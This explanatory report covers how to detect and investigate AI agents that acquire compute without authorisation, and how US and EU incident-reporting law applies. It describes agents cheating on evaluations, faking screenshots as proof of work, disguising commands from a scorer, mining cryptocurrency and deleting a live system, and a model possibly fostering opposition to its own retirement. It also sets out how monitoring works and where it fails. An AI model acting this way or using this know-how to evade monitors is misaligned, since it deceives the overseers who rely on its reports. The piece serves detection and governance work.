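False support doesn't always help a project. An opinion column in The Blaze, *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse*, describes nearly 300 almost identical emails supporting a data centre in Coweta, Oklahoma, one of them in a dead man's name. The developer abandoned the project after strong local opposition and scrutiny of the emails. The column is openly hostile to the project and relies largely on one local activist, so its account of who was behind the emails needs independent confirmation.

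None of these cases contains evidence that an AI system began a campaign without a human request. Planning Magazine describes a British service that is harder to classify. A citizen can register an objection to housing projects, and the system automatically sends it to every project under review. The citizen requested the advocacy but may not know which projects received the objection. A reviewer would have to check what the person authorised, as with a delegated acquisition of compute.

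Repeated wording is a poor way to detect AI in such campaigns, because identical letters can come from a fixed template and a language model can easily write 20,000 different ones. Investigators should look for the accounts and payments behind the letters rather than rely on their style.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o in deciding when to retire it, according to Fortune (2026). Running a model takes compute, so the protest temporarily changed how OpenAI allocated its capacity. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a second campaign to keep it.

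In this episode, users campaigned to keep an AI system running after the system's own behaviour had helped to form their attachment to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence people so much that they actively oppose its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

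The users gave their own reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some had built their work around it, thought its replacement less creative or objected to losing the choice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original X posts with the campaign's hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026. The reasons given included the value of a long relationship with the model and doubts about whether the replacement was adequate. People have also campaigned to save television programmes and discontinued products, so loyalty to a familiar service is enough to explain much of the campaign.

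The #keep4o movement's organisers openly presented themselves as people, and their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes a global coalition of AI users and developers. Some may have used GPT-4o to write their posts, but the advocacy would still have a human sponsor. The case would be different if GPT-4o had suggested the campaign to users who hadn't thought of one.

The posts alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Wu classified them by theme, reason and demand, which doesn't show who had the idea to protest. An investigator would need the conversations that came before the posts to see whether the user or the model first mentioned protest. OpenAI could search its stored conversations for this, subject to its privacy rules, and compare GPT-4o with models that nobody campaigned to keep. If GPT-4o encouraged protest only after a user had complained, it was probably just agreeing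 with the user, as it did about many other things.

### Tests a company can run

A company that wants to know how much AI advice affects its own investments can start by recording which investment papers an AI system drafted. The record should include the model's version, the prompts, the first draft and the changes people made. It should also include what the responsible manager wanted before reading any AI advice. If she wrote down 1,000 GPUs on Monday, read the model's paper on Tuesday and asked for 1,400 on Wednesday, the paper is an obvious possible cause of the increase. One such case proves little, because she may also have talked to a customer on Tuesday, but a consistent rise across fifty cases would be hard to explain by customer conversations.

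The company can then have a person or a different model write a random half of the proposals from the same data, without the decision-makers knowing who or what wrote each one. Random assignment is important because managers may otherwise give AI systems the larger or more urgent projects. A human author or a simple statistical forecast is a better comparison than a second language model. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned in the same direction, so replacing one with another might not remove the bias.

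Another useful test is to offer the model a choice between options of equal value that need different amounts of compute. For example, one option might be to rent 500 more GPUs and the other to have engineers make the existing software faster, with the same expected saving, cost and risk. If the model chooses the GPUs in far more than half of such cases, it is biased towards compute. The test depends on the options being equal, which people have to judge before they see the model's answers. The company should also vary the order and wording of the options, because a model may choose whichever comes first.

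For public advocacy, investigators mainly need to trace the sponsor. They can contact the people named on a sample of comments, then follow the internet addresses, accounts and payments behind the rest. Torrez asked the New Mexico Environment Department to preserve addresses and submission times, and asked the developers and their consultants to keep the corresponding records. If the evidence leads to a client who ordered the campaign, a person sponsored it even if AI wrote every word. If it leads to an agent's session, investigators have to read the instructions, because the agent may have been told only to "build support for the project" and decided on its own to submit false comments.

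Finally, the company can compare its approvals with independent forecasts of demand. To keep the forecasts independent, the forecasters should not see the AI system's paper or consult the same model, and they should commit to their numbers before the board meets. Suppose the board's approvals exceed these forecasts by 15% when an AI system drafted the paper and by 5% when a person did. The gap of 10 percentage points is better evidence of the AI system's influence than the 15%, because human proposals also tend to be optimistic.

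### A worked example

Suppose a company prepares 400 comparable cases in which it could expand its computing capacity or keep it as it is. It assigns 200 at random to AI models and the other 200 to human analysts, who work without AI. The models recommend expansion in 124 cases, or 62%, and the analysts in 100, or 50%. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

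The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 12, or from about 2 to 22 points. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the company has reasonable evidence that the models recommend expansion more often than its analysts do. The size of the difference is very uncertain, and could be as small as four extra recommendations in 200 cases or as large as 44.

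The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 cases in each group were really 40 cases, each worded five ways, and all five wordings of a case got the same answer, the interval would widen to about −10 to 34 points and the test would show very little.

Models that favor expansion more often than the analysts do may be right. If expansion would have paid off in 60% of the cases, the models were closer to the right rate and the analysts were too cautious. To find out, the company would need to know how similar past decisions turned out.

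The result doesn't establish a motive either. The models may be optimistic about any kind of growth or have learned enthusiasm for AI from their training text, or the company may have instructed them to avoid shortages. A model that sought compute for its own use could also produce the same 62%. Further versions of the test can help separate these explanations.

| Change to the test | If the tilt remains | If the tilt disappears |
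|---|---|---|
| Ask about warehouses instead of compute | The models probably favour expansion in general | The tilt is specific to compute or AI |
| Remove any instruction to avoid shortages | The instruction wasn't the main cause | The company's own wording probably caused it |
| Use a model from another developer | The cause may be something the models share, such as training text | The cause is probably specific to the first model |
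| Say that the new machines can never run the model or its successors | There is little sign that the model favours itself | The model may be responding to its own benefit, or to a story about AI that the wording suggests |

Even the last of these results would leave some doubt about whether the model has a lasting aim, because it could be imitating a self-interested AI from fiction. The cases should look like ordinary planning documents, since a model may answer differently if it recognises a test.

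The result also doesn't show that the recommendations changed what the company bought. If the board approved 45% of the cases in each group, for example, the tilt in the recommendations had no visible effect on its decisions. To measure an effect, the company has to count approvals as well as recommendations, and the directors must not know who wrote each paper.

Such an effect would be hard to detect. If directors followed the paper's recommendation in a quarter of cases and otherwise decided as they would have anyway, a 12-point tilt would raise approvals by 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the company would need about 4,400 cases in each group, and no company makes that many large investments. The company could instead run the test on the smaller requests for compute that managers decide every day, or give executives realistic papers about invented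 projects. It could also record how many GPUs they approve, which gives more information than a yes or no. It would still have to assume that directors would respond the same way to a real contract worth billions.

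## Investigating an anomaly and reporting it

A missing approval, an unexplained remainder or an unfamiliar cloud login can raise an alarm without showing who or what was responsible. Investigators should first preserve the logs and limit the resource, then list the possible explanations and find the observation that best separates them. They should attribute the acquisition last, because an early guess affects which evidence people look for. ROME's developers, for example, first suspected an ordinary security problem.

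### Preserving evidence and limiting the resource

Some evidence lasts only minutes. A machine's memory disappears when it restarts, and an agent may delete its working files when it finishes a task. Investigators should copy the job logs, cloud audit logs, network records and agent transcripts to storage that neither the agent nor its owner can edit. They also need everything the agent read, in case any of that material contained an instruction. They will need the exact model version, prompts and settings to repeat the task later, but the developer may soon replace the model.

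Clock differences can ruin this evidence. If the firewall's clock in the ROME case had been five minutes fast and the agent had acted every few seconds, the developers would have matched each alert to the wrong action. Investigators should therefore record how much each system's clock differs from a common reference.

Investigators can limit the resource by suspending its credentials and cutting its network connection, but leaving the machine on so that they can still copy its memory. They should do the same for any sub-agents and scheduled scripts that trace back to the request. A mistaken pause usually does little harm. For example, pausing a 32-GPU job for two hours wastes 64 GPU-hours. Failing to pause can do far more harm, as OpenAI found after its staff traced a suspicious scan to a test run on 27 June 2026 and let the run continue. If an agent is already harming someone outside the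 company, investigators should stop it before copying anything.

### What each explanation predicts

Seven explanations account for most alarms. The last column of the table assumes that investigators repeat the task with the same model, prompts and inputs in a copy of the environment that has no connection to real systems.

| Explanation | Approvals | Timing | Model logs | Beneficiary | When repeated in isolation |
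|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Valid for every real job | Follows accounting dates or a meter change | No matching command | Nobody | Direct measurement finds no extra use |
| Misconfiguration | Valid for the original job | Starts after someone changes a setting | Ordinary commands with an unexpected effect | Nobody, or the assigned team | Recurs with the old setting and stops with the correct one |
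| Outside intruder | None, or a stolen credential | Continues while the agent is idle | No matching command | A stranger | Doesn't recur |
| Employee misuse | None, or a false purpose | Follows the employee's sessions | No matching command, or the employee's instruction | The employee or an associate | Recurs only with the employee's instruction |
| Delegated agent within its grant | Cover the use | Falls within the assigned task | A launch command that fits the task | The assigned team | Usually recurs, within the limit |
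| Agent serving an outsider | Cover the agent but not the outsider's use | Follows a message or document | The outsider's request, then the launch command | The outsider | Stops when investigators remove the request |
| Agent acting without instruction | None for this use | Coincides with the agent's actions | A launch command that nobody asked for | The assigned task, or nobody obvious | Recurs in some runs without any outside request |

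An anomaly can have more than one correct explanation. Bollinger and colleagues write that the Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system was working as designed. Its permissions allowed the deletion, but the agent also chose it over an ordinary repair. If an investigator reported only "excessive permissions", the company would fix the permissions but not learn how the agent makes such choices.

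The most useful evidence is evidence that would differ between the remaining explanations. Suppose a 16-GPU job ran overnight under an engineer's account with no approval on record. The missing approval doesn't help much, because an intruder, an employee, an agent or an engineer who forgot the paperwork could all have started the job without it. A launch command in an agent's transcript at the moment the job started would largely rule out an intruder or an employee working by hand. Investigators could then search the agent's inputs for a request, to see whether the agent was acting for someone else or without instruction. If the transcript is missing, they can check where the results went. A trained model copied to an unfamiliar address suggests an outsider, whether or not an agent did the copying.

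Repeating the task helps, but a few clean runs prove little because models don't behave identically each time. If an agent starts an extra job in 5% of runs, 20 repeats would all be clean 36% of the time. Investigators would need 59 repeats to reduce that chance below 5%. The agent may also behave differently in a repeat run because it recognises a test, or because the original run depended on something outside it. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, for example, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

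Showing that an agent launched a job is much easier than showing that nobody told it to. One matching command is enough to show the launch, but ruling out an instruction requires searching every prompt, document, web page and message from another agent that could have contained one. If some of these records are missing, investigators should report that an agent launched the job and that they found no instruction, and leave open whether there was one.

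### How much an alarm proves

Because unauthorised acquisition is rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. At a hypothetical company, agents launch 100,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are unauthorised. A detector that catches 90% of the unauthorised jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 9 of the 10 and about 1,000 of the remaining 99,990. The company therefore receives about 1,009 alarms a month, of which about 0.9% are real.

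Other signals can raise this probability. The calculation uses odds, the number of real cases for each false one, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new signal:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After the alarm, the odds are 9 to 1,000, or 0.009. A second, independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises them to 0.45, which is a probability of 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. A third independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 9, which is a probability of about 90%.

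Waiting for all three signals would make the company miss most of the real cases. Suppose the second signal appears in 75% of unauthorised jobs and 1.5% of legitimate ones, and the third in 60% and 3%. About 22 of the 1,009 flagged jobs would show the second signal, and only four or five would also show the third. About four of those would be unauthorised, so the company would miss six of the original ten. It would do better to investigate all 22, which is still manageable, whereas spending half an hour on each of the 1,009 flagged jobs would take about 500 hours a month.

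#### When signals share a cause

The 90% figure is valid only if legitimate jobs that show one of the signals are no more likely than other legitimate jobs to show the rest, which often isn't true. Suppose the second signal is a missing approval and the third is a missing parent task. If the company records approvals and parent tasks in the same database, every job launched during an outage will be missing both records.

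If the two records are always missing together, the third signal adds nothing and the probability stays at 31%. In a milder case, 30% of legitimate jobs without an approval also lack a parent task, instead of the 3% in the original calculation. The third signal's likelihood ratio then falls from 20 to 2, and the probability rises only to 47%. A firewall alert, a job log and a reply from the named beneficiary make a better combination than three fields from one record, because signals from different systems are less likely to fail together.

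#### When the base rate is a guess

The assumption of 10 unauthorised jobs in 100,000 also affects the result. The following table changes only this number.

| Unauthorised jobs per 100,000 | Probability after the alarm | After the second signal | After the third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 4% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 82% | 99% |

No developer has published a base rate for unauthorised compute use, and one can't be calculated from the recorded cases. A company could estimate its own rate by reviewing a random sample of jobs, but the sample would have to be very large. If reviewers examine *n* jobs and find no unauthorised ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 jobs would therefore be compatible with as many as 1,000 unauthorised jobs in 100,000. Ruling out a rate above 10 in 100,000 would require a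 clean sample of 30,000, and the reviewers would have to recognise every unauthorised job they saw.

Until a company has such a sample, it should report a range. With three independent signals, "between 47% and 99%, depending on how common this is" describes the evidence more accurately than "90%". Pausing the job is sensible even at 47%, but the range doesn't justify publicly blaming an AI system.

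### Testing the monitoring with planted cases

A company can plant harmless unauthorised acquisitions to estimate how many real ones it would catch. A small team could write a test agent that starts a four-GPU job without approval, keeps a job running past its expiry date or submits twenty requests just below the approval limit. The jobs would do meaningless arithmetic, with a cap on GPU-hours and no access to outside networks. The team wouldn't warn the people who handle alarms, but would give one senior manager a sealed list of the planted jobs so that nobody later mistakes a test for a real case.

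Suppose the monitoring catches 45 of 50 planted jobs. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few jobs the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Detection may also be weaker for some methods. If the monitoring caught all 25 jobs that tried to contact outside addresses, it caught only 20 of the 25 that stayed within the cluster. A company should therefore calculate the rate for each method separately.

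The test should continue until someone suspends the job. OpenAI's response to the 27 June alert would have passed a test that ended with detection but failed one that also measured whether staff acted.

Planted cases can also test whether investigators attribute jobs correctly. The company could have an employee start one job by hand, plant a document with instructions for an agent to start another, and use a wrong setting to duplicate a third. If investigators blame an agent for all three, the company will learn that they tend to assume an agent is responsible.

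Even a perfect score would leave important errors unmeasured. The test covers only methods the team thought of. A capable agent might also notice which requests the company blocks and change its approach, which a scripted job doesn't do. The score doesn't measure false alarms, which the company can estimate only by investigating ordinary jobs that its monitoring flagged. It doesn't help estimate the base rate either, because the team chose how many cases to plant.

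### A model's stated reasoning as evidence

The commands and results in a transcript are good evidence of what happened if the company's software recorded them and the agent couldn't edit them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning is the model's own account, and evidence from 2026 gives investigators good reason to check it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a METR report that found AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model was supposed to update a web app, but took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A model that fabricates proof of its work could also give a false reason for requesting compute. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts, and some disguised their commands. Agents that expect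 someone to check their reasoning may write it to satisfy that reader.

METR still used the same transcripts to work out why the agents attacked. An interest in the scorer explained their actions better than a wish to steal answers did. Stated reasoning is more credible when it explains something that other motives don't.

An ordinary explanation for a compute request is weak evidence that the request was authorised. If agents give one for 95% of authorised requests and 80% of unauthorised ones, its likelihood ratio in favour of unauthorised use is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which would barely change an investigator's estimate. A statement with details that investigators can check is much more useful. If an agent's reasoning mentions an account on an outside service, and investigators find the account with a stolen credential in it, they have evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

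Comparing what a system says with what it does can be a way to detect a problem. Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking for "capability concealment", in which a system gives plausible justifications that hide how much it is really doing. They make this one of their three priorities, rating its detection value high but its feasibility medium. For compute, this means checking an agent's stated purpose against the GPU-hours it used, the files it produced and the code that ran.

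Investigators can also test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose an agent writes that it rented eight extra GPUs to meet a deadline. Investigators could run the task 40 times with the deadline and 40 times without it. If the agent rents the GPUs in 30 runs with the deadline and 28 without, the deadline explains little of its behaviour. If it rents them in 30 runs with the deadline and 3 without, the stated reason is probably correct.

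Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is less reliable. The model generates a new answer, often without access to its earlier reasoning, and a question such as "Why did you hide this job?" suggests what the investigator expects to hear. Investigators also shouldn't rely on the suspected model to interpret the transcripts, since it may adopt the agent's viewpoint, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did for METR. A model's reasoning can help investigators decide where to look and which explanation to test, but they shouldn't base the attribution on it alone.

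### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised compute use is not one of these incidents by itself. The three laws share a definition with four categories, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
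2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or theft, or evading the developer's or user's control. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they don't apply to a smaller model, whatever it does.

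| Rules | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
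| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline |

The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois terms come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed act by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

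#### Whether the state laws cover compute

An agent that secretly trained an extra model on its developer's cluster would probably not trigger a report under the categories that require harm. Nobody would have been injured, and the loss would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

Deception is the most likely reason a report would be mandatory. If the agent falsified its provenance record to hide the training job, it would have deceived its developer to defeat monitoring. The developer would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the laws don't specify how much compute or what kind of use would be enough. A hidden run that made the model better at cyberattacks would be a stronger case for reporting than one that mined cryptocurrency.

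The Hugging Face incident shows how narrow the definition is. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena compared the incident with each part of the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit cyberattack skills but not an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

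METR later found that the agents that disguised commands had named the automated scorer as their target. Whether this counts as deceiving the developer may depend partly on how much one trusts the agents' stated reasoning.

California decided that the incident was not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed its role on 21 July.

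Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must establish deception or increased risk before it has to report, although the purpose of reporting is to help governments find out about them. They would base the duty to report on whether the information could change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. This is a good argument for a lower threshold, but the threshold would have to apply to investigated cases rather than alarms. Otherwise, the developer in the worked example would send its regulator about 12,000 reports a year, more than 99% of them false.

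#### When the deadline starts

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start before investigators have finished, because it begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Neither law sets a probability threshold for reasonable belief, so a company that waited until it was 90% sure might already be late. Developers should decide in advance who makes this judgement and record what that person knew at each stage.

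A report doesn't need a full attribution. The three laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. The reporting systems also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers in California and New York can amend a report later, so an early report could state that an agent launched the job and that investigators are still checking whether a person instructed it to.

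#### Other duties that may cover compute

Unauthorised compute use may also matter under these laws even if no single case is reportable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and all three states require regular summaries of internal risk. A pattern of agents bypassing compute limits would be relevant to both the framework and the summaries.

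A large developer's framework can create duties that the law doesn't impose directly. IRMI, which publishes commentary on risk and insurance, explains that New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. A large developer that promises in its framework to investigate every unapproved training run could face a penalty if it fails to investigate one. In Illinois, independent auditors will check large developers' compliance with the framework requirements from 2028. Compute records would be an obvious thing to examine if the framework mentions them.

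#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, and they can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

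Unauthorised compute use isn't on this list either, but the code's category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require an injury or a billion-dollar loss. So an agent that broke into another company's servers to use its GPUs would be more likely to trigger a report under the code than under the state laws. If it used spare GPUs in its developer's own cluster, it probably wouldn't trigger a report under the code or the state laws, unless it also caused a serious breach or other listed harm.

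OpenAI has since asked California to expand SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes what happened to Hugging Face. The proposal would not cover ROME's mining, which used its developers' own GPUs and took no third party's data. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls, which could make it harder for a model to divert its developer's compute but wouldn't necessarily require anyone to report it.
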